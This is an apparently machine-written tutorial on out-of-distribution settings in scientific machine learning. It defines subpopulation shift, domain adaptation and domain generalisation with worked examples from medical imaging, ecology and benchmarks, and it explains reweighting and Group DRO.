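# Domain generalisation, subpopulation shift and domain adaptation: choosing an out-of-distribution setting for scientific prediction

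## Domains and distribution shift

Scientists train predictive models on cases with known outcomes, then use them to predict the outcomes of new cases, which often differ from the training cases. A hospital may use a tumour detector trained only on slides from other hospitals, and an ecologist may map forest biomass in places where nobody has measured a tree. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The damage depends on what has changed, and researchers' options for limiting it depend on what they know about the new cases in advance.

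The CAP Sleep Database is an open collection of overnight recordings of brain, heart and muscle signals from healthy people and patients with sleep disorders. Several groups have built classifiers that identify the disorder from a short segment of a recording, with reported accuracies as high as 0.989. In *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026) rebuilt four of these classifiers and tested them on 94 people in five classes (four disorders and healthy controls). When they assigned segments to training and test data at random, the classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates in the five classes) of 0.680 to 0.991. When they changed only the split, keeping all of each person's segments on the same side, the scores dropped to between 0.177 and 0.415, compared with about 0.2 for guessing.

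The structure of the database explains this. Each person contributed one night, and every segment of that night carries the same diagnosis. A model that can recognise a recording from quirks of the person or the equipment can therefore infer the diagnosis when other segments of the same night are in the training data. That ability doesn't help with a new patient. Some real signal probably remains, since a simple regression on whole-night features reached 0.572 on unseen patients, although a model given only the patient's age reached 0.504.

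Other fields show the same pattern as sleep research. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, re-examined a leak detector for pipes that carry gas and liquid together. Its accuracy was 93.3% on later parts of recordings from flow conditions included in training, and 59.1% on flow conditions absent from training.

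### Training, validation and test data

Researchers usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters. They use the validation set (called the tuning set in some fields) to make choices that training does not settle, such as the size of a neural network or when to stop training. The test set gives the final score, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, reserves the word "test" for data that play no role in development.

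In the standard view, given in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a test score estimates expected performance on new data from the same distribution. A distribution, written $P(X,Y)$, gives the probability of each combination of input $X$ (such as a chest X-ray) and outcome $Y$ (such as pneumonia or not). The usual theory assumes that all data points, past and future, are independent draws from one such distribution. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) calls this the most fundamental assumption in machine learning and adds that it often fails in practice.

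Ordinary training leans on the same assumption. Let $L(f(x),y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the prediction $f(x)$ gets further from the true outcome $y$. The quantity a researcher cares about is the true risk, the average loss over the whole distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[L(f(X),Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $P$. What they can compute is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model with the lowest value of it from some family $\mathcal{F}$:

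$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The empirical risk approaches the true risk as the training set grows, so minimising the empirical risk comes close to minimising the true risk (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*). This argument applies only to the distribution the training data came from.

In-distribution (ID) evaluation uses fresh data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation uses data from a different one. The distinction is binary, but real shifts vary in size. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite, climate and terrain data, on map squares one kilometre wide. When they set aside random squares for testing,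 the model explained about half of the variation in biomass ($R^2 = 0.53$). They then tested on one square at a time, after removing all training data within a chosen radius of it. At 50 km the model explained about 15% of the variation, and beyond 100 km practically none. A model given only the map coordinates did about as well at every distance, so the original model had mostly been using the satellite and climate data to infer a square's location. The score from random squares is a reasonable estimate of performance in gaps between measured plots, but it is far too high for remote forests.

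### Domains and mixtures

In these cases, the patient, the flow condition and the stretch of forest are each a domain, meaning a group of data points that share an origin. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with the kind of shifts that arise in practice. Its domains include hospitals, wildlife cameras, batches of laboratory experiments and molecular scaffolds (clusters of molecules with similar structure). The number of domains in a dataset ranges from 5 hospitals to 120,084 scaffolds.

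The same data can often be grouped into domains in more than one way. Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, grouped 23,620 solar cells by identical recipe, by publication and by institution. The best of thirteen models missed a cell's efficiency by 1.97 percentage points on average under a random split, by 2.40 with identical recipes kept together, by 2.83 on new publications and by 2.91 on new institutions. Although none of the models had the publication or the institution as an input, Han and Zhou attribute part of the advantage of shared origin to each institution's systematic biases, which a model still picks up.

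Koh and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$. The source, which is the distribution that supplies the training data, and the target, to which the researcher will apply the model, are both mixtures of these:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$, and the weights in each mixture add up to one. A weight of zero means the domain is absent.

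In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, for example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays pooled from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested it on X-rays from a third hospital system, Indiana University's network.

| Domain | X-rays | Share with pneumonia | Source weight | Target weight |
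|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% | 0.73 | 0 |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% | 0 | 1 |

The source weights are each system's share of the pooled images. The team trained on 70% of the patients in each system, so these shares stay about the same in the training set. The pneumonia rate in the source is 0.73 × 1.2% + 0.27 × 34.2%, or about 10%, which matches none of the three hospital systems. The rate in the target is 1%. If the target were an equal mix of NIH and Mount Sinai images, its rate would be about 18%, even though nothing had changed within either system.

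The source risk is likewise a weighted average, $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} R_d(f)$, where $R_d(f)$ is the model's average loss in domain $d$. ERM on the pooled images therefore counts NIH almost three times as heavily as Mount Sinai, simply because NIH has more images. If a model errs on 5% of NIH images and 20% of Mount Sinai images, its source error is about 9%. With the two weights swapped, the same model has an error of about 16%. We can't calculate the error on Indiana images this way, because Indiana's risk has weight zero in the source sum.

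The real network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without, was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospital systems, NIH and Mount Sinai, but 0.815 in Indiana. Mixing data from the two systems had made the hospital system predictive of pneumonia, a pattern that neither system has by itself. Ranking X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a second network could identify the system for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

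Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing new training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two systems. With pneumonia at 5% in both, the network scored about the same on the pool and in Indiana. With 9% in one system and 1% in the other, its score rose on the pool but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in disease rates can cause the problem, though the team could not rule out other hospital-specific biases in the original data.

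### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The mixture formula describes where the data come from. Another way to describe a shift is by which part of $P(X,Y)$ changes. This joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y|X)$, the distribution of the inputs times the distribution of the outcome given the input, or equally as $P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$. For example, pathologists stain tissue before they look at it under a microscope, and laboratories stain differently. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which staining was the main source of variation between hospitals in datasets like theirs. Image colours change from one hospital to the next, while the features that mark tissue as tumour presumably do not.

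Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, $P(Y)$. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that the label shift assumption used in theory also holds $P(X|Y)$ fixed, so people with the disease look the same everywhere and only their proportion differs. The difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates, 34.2% and 1.0%, is a label shift, though the hospitals also differ in many other ways.

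Even a pure label shift changes the probability of pneumonia given the same X-ray. Suppose a certain shadow appears in every hospital on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate and a 7% chance at Indiana's.

Conditional shift, also known as concept shift, is a change in $P(Y|X)$, the relation between input and outcome. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) gives an example from children's chest X-rays. A classifier that received only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions and compression settings, predicted pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 within the training pool but 0.496, about chance, on the official test set. In the pool, the images of sick and healthy children differed in how they were stored or processed, and this relation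 between file and diagnosis did not hold in the test set.

The inputs in that example were unusual, and whether a conditional shift occurs depends on what counts as $X$. The relation between a shadow on the lung and pneumonia may well have been stable across the two sets of images, while the relation between file size and pneumonia was not.

Missing inputs can have the same effect. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from five clinical trials to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve over four weeks of treatment. Balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) averaged 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial and 0.54 on patients from another trial. One reason, they suggest, is that outcomes depend on context, such as how a trial recruits patients or runs the treatment. These features are the same for everyone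 in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect, and two patients with identical records may have different prospects in different trials. They also suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, or that the trials recorded too little about them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

Authors define "covariate shift" differently. Many use it to mean that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y|X)$ stays fixed, but others mean only that the inputs change. Tamang and colleagues use both senses in one survey. The abstract describes covariate shift only as features differing between training and test data, while the formal definition adds the fixed $P(Y|X)$. A rule that is correct for the source stays correct in the target under the first definition, but may not under the second. It is safer to read the term as a change in $P(X)$ and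 to treat a stable $P(Y|X)$ as a separate claim that needs its own support.

### Why no method copes with every shift

Some assumption linking the source and target domains is unavoidable. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, source inputs all lie in region A, and target inputs all lie in a separate region B. Consider two possible worlds in which the correct answers are the same in A but opposite in B. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any training method produces the same model. Each of its predictions in B is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates in B add up to 100%, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. More source data would not help, and neither would inputs from B without their outcomes, because both are the same in the two worlds.

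The construction also shows that some plausible-sounding assumptions are insufficient. In each world a single fixed rule links inputs to outcomes everywhere, so $P(Y|X)$ never changes and the rule would be a perfect model for both source and target, but the source data cannot identify it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem that covariate shift in the narrow sense, even combined with the existence of one model that is accurate on both source and target, does not guarantee success. The two worlds lack a third condition, that the source and target inputs are close under a suitable measure of distance. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different formal setting, where any guarantee requires structural assumptions that relate the region the learner observes to the region where it has to perform.

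Useful predictions outside the training data are still possible, because the world is usually more regular than the construction. The practical task is to say which regularity a model relies on. Koh and colleagues note that nobody can expect a model to generalise to arbitrary shifts, so every dataset in their benchmark has several training domains and records which domain each data point belongs to. For example, training on slides from several hospitals lets a model learn that colour varies while tumours keep their shape. That helps at a new hospital only if its slides differ from the others in roughly the way the others differ among themselves. The three standard settings, subpopulation shift, domain adaptation and domain generalisation, each make a different assumption about what the source and the target have in common.

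## How the three settings differ

The mixture formula is enough to define two of the three settings. Write $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$ for the set of domains that have a positive weight in the source, and $\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}$ for the set that have a positive weight in the target. In subpopulation shift, as Koh and colleagues define it, every target domain is also a source domain, but the weights differ:

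$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}, \qquad q^{\text{test}} \neq q^{\text{train}}$$

In domain generalisation, the source and the target have no domain in common, and researchers have no data from the target domains during training:

$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} = \emptyset$$

Domain adaptation is defined by the data researchers have, not by the weights alone. They have labelled examples (inputs with known outcomes) from the source and some data from the target, usually inputs without outcomes.

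Subpopulation shift can lower a model's accuracy even though the training data include every group. In the earlier X-ray example, swapping the weights of NIH and Mount Sinai was enough to raise the error from about 9% to about 16%. There is a limit to the damage, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest term:

$$\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} R_d(f) \;\le\; \max_d R_d(f)$$

The model in that example had its highest error, 20%, on Mount Sinai images, so no mix of the two systems can push its overall error above 20%. Researchers use worst-group error in this setting because it gives an upper limit on the error for every possible mix, so they don't need to know how the proportions will change. The limit is no longer valid if a hospital's own images change, because the formula varies only the weights $q_d$ and keeps the distributions $P_d$ fixed.

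In domain generalisation, the source error puts no such limit on the target error, because the target domains have weight zero in the source. Researchers rely instead on some regularity that several source domains share. Koh and colleagues typically judge the result by the average error on the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) note in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that work on causality calls the same setting learning from multiple environments.

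The usual form of domain adaptation uses unlabelled inputs. For this form, Koh and colleagues assume a large sample of inputs from each target distribution and the resources to train a separate model for each. For example, someone classifying land use from satellite images could collect recent images of every continent and train one model per continent. Test-time adaptation can require much less, because a finished model adapts to a small batch of target inputs without the original training data. Koh and colleagues regard this as a difference of degree.

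### Which data each setup receives

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tabulate the data that nine kinds of learning receive. In words, their table is as follows.

| Setup | Data in training | Domain in which the model makes predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Generative learning | Unlabelled inputs from one domain | None |
| Unsupervised learning | Unlabelled inputs from one domain | The same domain |
| Supervised learning | Labelled examples from one domain | The same domain |
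| Semi-supervised learning | Labelled examples and unlabelled inputs from one domain | The same domain |
| Multitask learning | Labelled examples from several domains | The same several domains |
| Continual learning | Labelled examples from an endless series of domains | Every domain in the series |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled examples from several domains, unlabelled inputs from one further domain | The further domain |
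| Transfer learning | Unlabelled inputs from several domains, labelled examples from one further domain | The further domain |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from several domains | One further domain |

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation both train on labelled data from the old domains. The only difference is that domain adaptation also uses unlabelled inputs from the new domain. In transfer learning, the data from the old domains is unlabelled and the data from the new domain is labelled.

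The table has no row for subpopulation shift. Multitask learning comes closest, because the model trains on labelled examples from several domains and then makes predictions in those same domains. But the table covers only data access. Subpopulation shift also involves a change in the domains' proportions between training and testing, and models are usually scored on their worst domain.

### Three questions behind the names

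The three settings differ in whether the target domains appear in the labelled training data, what other target data researchers have, and whether average or worst-group error matters. The term "subpopulation shift" usually specifies which domains were seen in training and which error matters, while "domain adaptation" mainly specifies the other target data available. "Domain generalisation" specifies all three, though the type of error less firmly.

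The answers can vary independently, and some of the resulting combinations have no established name.

| Target domains in the labelled training data? | Other target data | Average error counts | Worst-group error counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | No established name | Subpopulation shift |
| Yes | Unlabelled inputs | Domain adaptation, for example to estimate the new proportions | No established name |
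| No | None | Domain generalisation | Hybrid setting |
| No | Unlabelled inputs | Domain adaptation | No established name |
| No | A few labelled examples | Domain adaptation with labels, or transfer learning | No established name |

The unnamed combination in the top row is the easiest. If a researcher knows the new weights and has measured the error in each domain, the target error is the weighted sum of those errors.

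Koh and colleagues call a setting hybrid when it combines domain generalisation with subpopulation shift. In one of their datasets, a model predicts the star rating of a product review. None of the reviewers in the test set appear in the training set. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so a model must be accurate for nearly all reviewers to score well.

Another of their hybrid datasets shows that an application can combine the settings in a way that has no name. A model estimates household wealth from satellite images. It is trained on countries where field surveys have measured wealth and tested on new countries. The score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and measured wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. In real use, satellite images of the countries without surveys already exist, so a mapping team would have unlabelled target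 inputs as well as a worst-group criterion. The benchmark does not provide these images for training, which makes its task harder than the team's.

The answer to each question can change the score on its own. On the wealth data, Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, reported a worst-group correlation with ordinary training of 0.57 in countries that appeared in the training data and 0.45 in new ones. The choice between average and worst group also matters. In the land-use data of Koh and colleagues, the same model correctly classified 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa.

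### One task posed three ways

The tumour images in Koh and colleagues' benchmark come from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Pathologists outlined the tumours on ten slides from each hospital. Koh and colleagues cut these 50 slides into about 450,000 small patches, half of which contain tumour tissue, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains any. Data from these five hospitals can be used for all three settings.

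| Setting | Training data | Test data | Measure | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | Labelled slides from all five hospitals, in unequal numbers | Other slides from the same five | Accuracy at the worst hospital | The detector is at least about this accurate at each of these five hospitals, in any mix |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled slides from hospitals 1–3, unlabelled slides from hospital 5 | Other slides from hospital 5 | Average accuracy at hospital 5 | The detector works at hospital 5 if that hospital sends unlabelled slides and somebody retrains the model for it |
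| Domain generalisation | Labelled slides from hospitals 1–3 | Slides from hospital 5 | Average accuracy at hospital 5 | The detector worked at one hospital that contributed nothing, which is some evidence about other new hospitals |

In the domain adaptation and domain generalisation versions, hospital 4 supplies the validation data.

The subpopulation version needs test slides that are absent from training. In the benchmark, ordinary training reached 93.2% on images from hospitals 1–3, but those images were patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The score on new slides from a known hospital could well be lower. Koh and colleagues use these images only for validation. They left out an in-distribution test set because no laboratory would have labels for only a random part of a slide. The original Camelyon17 challenge has the split this version needs, with different slides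 from all five hospitals in its training and test sets.

The domain adaptation version is feasible because the full collection contains another 950 slides from the same hospitals, without tumour outlines. A good score would show that collecting unlabelled slides, retraining the model and then using it worked once. This would be of little use to a sixth hospital, which would have to go through the same steps.

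The domain generalisation version is the official task. Ordinary training reached 84.9% at hospital 4 and 70.3% at hospital 5, averaged over ten training runs. Part of the gap arises because Koh and colleagues used the score at hospital 4 to decide when to stop training. They had also picked hospital 5 for the test because its images looked the most unusual. The same detector would have looked much better if tested only at hospital 4, and Koh and colleagues observe that even a test at one outside hospital may not be enough.

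### Cases on the border

**A target domain that is very rare in training.** By the definition above, a hospital that supplied one slide in a thousand is a seen domain, and a target made up of its slides is a subpopulation shift. How much does the low source error promise in that case? Multiplying and dividing each term of the target risk by the source weight gives a bound:

$$R^{\text{test}}(f) = \sum_d \frac{q_d^{\text{test}}}{q_d^{\text{train}}}\, q_d^{\text{train}} R_d(f) \;\le\; \max_d \frac{q_d^{\text{test}}}{q_d^{\text{train}}} \; R^{\text{train}}(f)$$

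If a detector has a source error of 1% and the target is a single hospital that supplied 20% of the source data, the target error is at most 5%. If the hospital supplied only 0.1%, the bound is 1,000%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. The guarantee gradually disappears as the hospital's share of the source approaches zero, and subpopulation shift becomes domain generalisation.

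In an experiment by Piratla, models learned to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 50,000 training images. In nearly all of them the low digits were red and the high digits blue, but in about 50 the colours were reversed. The ordinary model classified none of the reversed test images correctly, so it was relying entirely on colour. A method that Piratla designed for this problem, which uses the group labels, classified 65.6% of them correctly. The 50 examples therefore contained information that a model trained without any reversed images would have lacked, so it makes sense to still call the group "seen". A report on such a model should also give the number of examples, because the term doesn't indicate it.

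*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cross-bias generalisation, where the target contains a new combination of attributes the system has already seen, from cross-domain generalisation, where the target contains something entirely new. Its example is a system that recognises office workers. Identifying person A the first time they wear person B's jacket is cross-bias generalisation, because the system has seen the person and the jacket but never together. Identifying someone in a party costume, which the system has never seen, is cross-domain generalisation.

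If each combination counts as a domain, the pair (person A, jacket B) has weight zero in the source mixture, so this is domain generalisation. Treating people and jackets as two separate sets of domains makes it look as if every domain was seen, which leads to expecting too much of the model. A new combination can still be easier than a wholly new domain. If a model has seen several scanners at several hospitals and only one pairing is missing, the other pairings show what a change of scanner does to an image. If each hospital has its own scanner, the effects of hospital and scanner cannot be separated. Mucsányi and colleagues call data in which all attributes vary together a diagonal dataset, and they note that it is impossible to tell from such data which attribute the task is about.

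FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a land-use dataset from Koh and colleagues, contains satellite images with 62 categories of building or land. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, but both sets cover the same five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The setting is therefore a hybrid of domain generalisation across years and subpopulation shift across regions. Models are scored by their accuracy in the region where they do worst.

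The two shifts make each other worse. Worst-region accuracy was 57.4% on images from the training distribution and 32.8% on later images. The differences between regions appeared only in the later images, so a test on images from familiar years would have missed them. The wealth-mapping data show a similar effect, but in the product reviews the differences between groups of reviewers were about the same for seen and unseen reviewers. Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the combination of shifts they expect in practice.

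**A few target labels.** Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten slides from hospital 5 into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The standard deviation between training runs was large, at 9.8 points after the change, but with ten runs each, the gain is still about three times its standard error. The choice of slide could also matter, and they tried only one.

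This is now domain adaptation with labels rather than domain generalisation, because the model has trained on target data and the aim is to do well at hospital 5. It is also formally a subpopulation shift with a very rare group, because the slide contributed about 5,000 of some 307,000 training patches, or less than 2%. "Domain adaptation with labels" is the more informative name, because the researchers know their target domain and measure only that one. Under either name, comparing 82.9% with the scores of methods that had no data from hospital 5 would be misleading.

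Koh and colleagues distinguish settings partly by whether domain labels, which record the domain each data point comes from, are available in training and at prediction time. Mucsányi and colleagues call the availability of these labels in training a hidden assumption of domain generalisation that few papers discuss. A method that needs to know which hospital each slide came from can't be used on a pooled archive that lacks this information.

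If the domain was seen in training, having its label at prediction time can change the problem completely. A detector that knows a slide comes from hospital 3 can use the hospital as an extra input or pass the slide to a model trained for hospital 3. This is usually not possible under subpopulation shift. Piratla studied bird photographs in which the background nearly always matches the bird (water birds on water, land birds on land), except in a small group of pictures. Separate classifiers for the matched and mismatched groups did extremely well. But no classifier that Piratla trained could tell which group a picture belonged to any better than chance, so the separate classifiers were useless without the group labels.

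A domain label such as "hospital 5" is uninformative by itself to a model that never trained on data from that hospital. It becomes useful when many inputs without target labels arrive together, because it identifies which of them come from the same hospital. A model that uses this grouping is doing domain adaptation, even if its training followed the rules of domain generalisation.

### How authors disagree about the names

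Mucsányi and colleagues warn that the definitions of these settings vary and that the exact components of a setting matter more than its name. The definitions differ enough to reverse the meaning of a result.

Papers disagree most clearly about the meaning of subpopulation shift. In *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) follow BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet photographs. A classifier might learn the category "small vehicle" from golf carts and race cars, and then have to recognise coupés and sedans as small vehicles. The test subpopulations never occur in training, which is the opposite of Koh and colleagues' definition. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe the problem as a variant of domain adaptation, although their method has no access to target data. In the terms used here, it is a hard version of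 domain generalisation, because the training images have no subpopulation labels. A method that does well on this test may not help a known but rare group of patients.

Piratla treats subpopulation shift as a special case of domain generalisation in which the new domains are mixtures of the old ones. He sees the crucial difference in how performance is measured, with worst-domain accuracy used for subpopulation shift and average accuracy for domain generalisation. His thesis defines domain generalisation as high accuracy on both seen and unseen domains, so a domain generalisation score could include domains the model trained on. Piratla also reports a practical weakness of the special-case view. Two methods from the thesis that had helped with new domains failed under subpopulation shift, largely because the groups differed so much in size.

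*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) defines subpopulation shift and domain generalisation by the support of each distribution (roughly, the set of inputs that can occur), not by domains. The setting is subpopulation shift if the target's support lies inside the source's, and domain generalisation if the target may contain inputs that cannot occur in the source. Every subpopulation shift in Koh and colleagues' sense is also one in Zhai's, because if each target domain has positive weight in the source, anything that can occur in the target can occur in the source.

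A new domain does not always contain inputs outside the range of the training data. Suppose the training data come from two hospitals, one treating patients aged 20 to 60 and the other patients aged 50 to 90, and the patients differ only in age. A third hospital, with patients aged 40 to 70, is a new domain, but any of its patients could have been treated at one of the first two. This is a subpopulation shift under Zhai's definition and domain generalisation under the definition by domains.

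Zhai argues that it is enough to study subpopulation shift for foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The argument is that inputs wholly outside the pretraining data are unlikely, and that developers normally fine-tune on the new distribution. The first reason is plausible for inputs, but in much scientific work labelled outcomes are scarce, and a model that has seen every kind of tissue image may still have labels from only three hospitals. The second reason assumes that developers have data from the target distribution, which they do not have in domain generalisation.

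Authors also disagree on whether domain adaptation can use labelled target data. Tamang and colleagues limit it to unlabelled target data and call the task transfer learning when the target data are labelled. Mucsányi and colleagues and Piratla allow either. Tamang and colleagues also place transfer learning, domain adaptation and domain generalisation under covariate shift in the narrow sense, with $P(Y|X)$ fixed. Applied strictly, that condition would exclude the pneumonia network's test in Indiana, where the lower disease rate also changed $P(Y|X)$.

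From here on, the terms have the meanings in the middle column.

| Term | Meaning from here on | Other meanings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | Every target domain has labelled training data, and the proportions change; worst-group error usually counts | Target groups absent from training (Mukherjee and colleagues); target inputs within the source's support (Zhai) |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data plus some target data, unlabelled unless stated otherwise | Unlabelled target data only (Tamang and colleagues) |
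| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several source domains, and no data of any kind from the target domains | Accuracy on seen and unseen domains together (Piratla); target inputs possibly outside the source's support (Zhai) |
| Hybrid setting | Target domains that are new in one respect, such as the year, combined with known groups or a worst-group measure | |

Definitions by domain are preferable mainly because researchers can check them. Records show which hospital a slide came from, so researchers can verify whether that hospital was in the training set. By contrast, whether one support lies inside another usually remains an assumption, because nobody can list all the images a hospital might produce.

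## Subpopulation shift: known groups in new proportions

In ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), a group's influence on the model is proportional to its size. If group A supplies 95% of the data and group B the other 5%, group A has 19 times as much influence.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 40% | 5.8% | 40% |
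| Model 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.2% | 12% |

Model 1 has the lower average error. It makes 4 fewer errors than model 2 per 100 cases in A, which lowers the average by 3.8 points, and 28 more per 100 cases in B, which raises it by only 1.4 points. Model 1 is the right choice if the mix stays the same and only the total number of errors matters.

Which model has the lower average error depends on B's share of the data, $p$. The average error in percent is $4+36p$ for model 1 and $8+4p$ for model 2, so model 2 is better when B makes up more than 12.5% of the data. If B grows to 20%, model 1 errs on 11.2% of cases and model 2 on 8.8%.

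*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves a general version of this. The change in overall error depends on how much the proportions change, how far apart the group errors are, and whether the shift is towards groups with higher error. With two groups, the overall error changes by the change in B's share times the difference between the group errors. When B grows from 5% to 20%, model 1's error therefore rises by 0.15 × 36 = 5.4 points and model 2's by 0.6. If a model has the same error in every group, its overall error doesn't change.

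Models do especially badly on small groups when a shortcut works for the majority. The bird photographs mentioned earlier are from the Waterbirds dataset, described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, so a network can do well in training by using the background. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

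### The worst-group objective

The alternative is to choose the model whose worst group does best:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_g}\,[L(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. For each candidate model, we find the group with the highest expected loss, then pick the model for which that loss is lowest. In the example this gives model 2, since 12% is less than 40%. The error on any mix of the groups is at most the worst-group error, so this objective protects against the least favourable mix.

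The protection raises average error by 2.4 points at the original 95/5 mix. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) reports the same kind of trade-off in simulated data on the time until an event such as death. Two groups were mixed 95/5 in the training data and 80/20 in the test data. Two robust methods could improve the model's ranking of cases in the worst group, but they made its overall ranking worse.

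### Reweighting

The simplest way to help a small group is to give its examples more weight. The researcher computes each group's share of the training data and divides each example's loss by its group's share. In the example, this gives each case from A a weight of about 1.05 and each case from B a weight of 20. Drawing equally many training examples from each group has the same aim.

Reweighting makes the training objective the average error on a 50/50 mix of the groups, which is 22% for model 1 and 10% for model 2. Minimising this average does not always minimise worst-group error. A third model that errs on 6% of A and 13% of B has a 50/50 average of 9.5%, so reweighting would favour it over model 2, although its worst-group error is higher (13% against 12%).

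Equal weights are only a rule of thumb, and so is collecting equal amounts of data from each group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy that an idealised classifier would reach on balanced test data after training on each of about 118,000 mixes of four groups. Balanced training data gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%. Some of these were substantially imbalanced, so a laboratory may not need full balance when one group is expensive to sample.

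### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts each group's weight during training according to how badly the model performs on that group. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every group $g$ the same weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and compute the model's loss on that example.
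3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to one.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the losses stay at 0.04 on A and 0.40 on B. B's weight rises from 50% to 59% after ten updates for each group, and to 97% after a hundred. In real training, the loss on B falls as the model adapts to it, and the weights stop moving once the two losses are equal. The method takes less than 5% more computing time than ordinary training.

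Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), training with the right fixed weights can give the same result as solving the worst-group problem, but finding those weights is just as hard. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, although a loss of 0.6 is possible.

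Group DRO can also fail when a large neural network fits its training data perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise, even though the model still fails on new examples from the small group. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained models to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with few blond men. With standard settings, the models trained with and without Group DRO both classified nearly all training images correctly, but both scored 41.1% on the worst group in new images.

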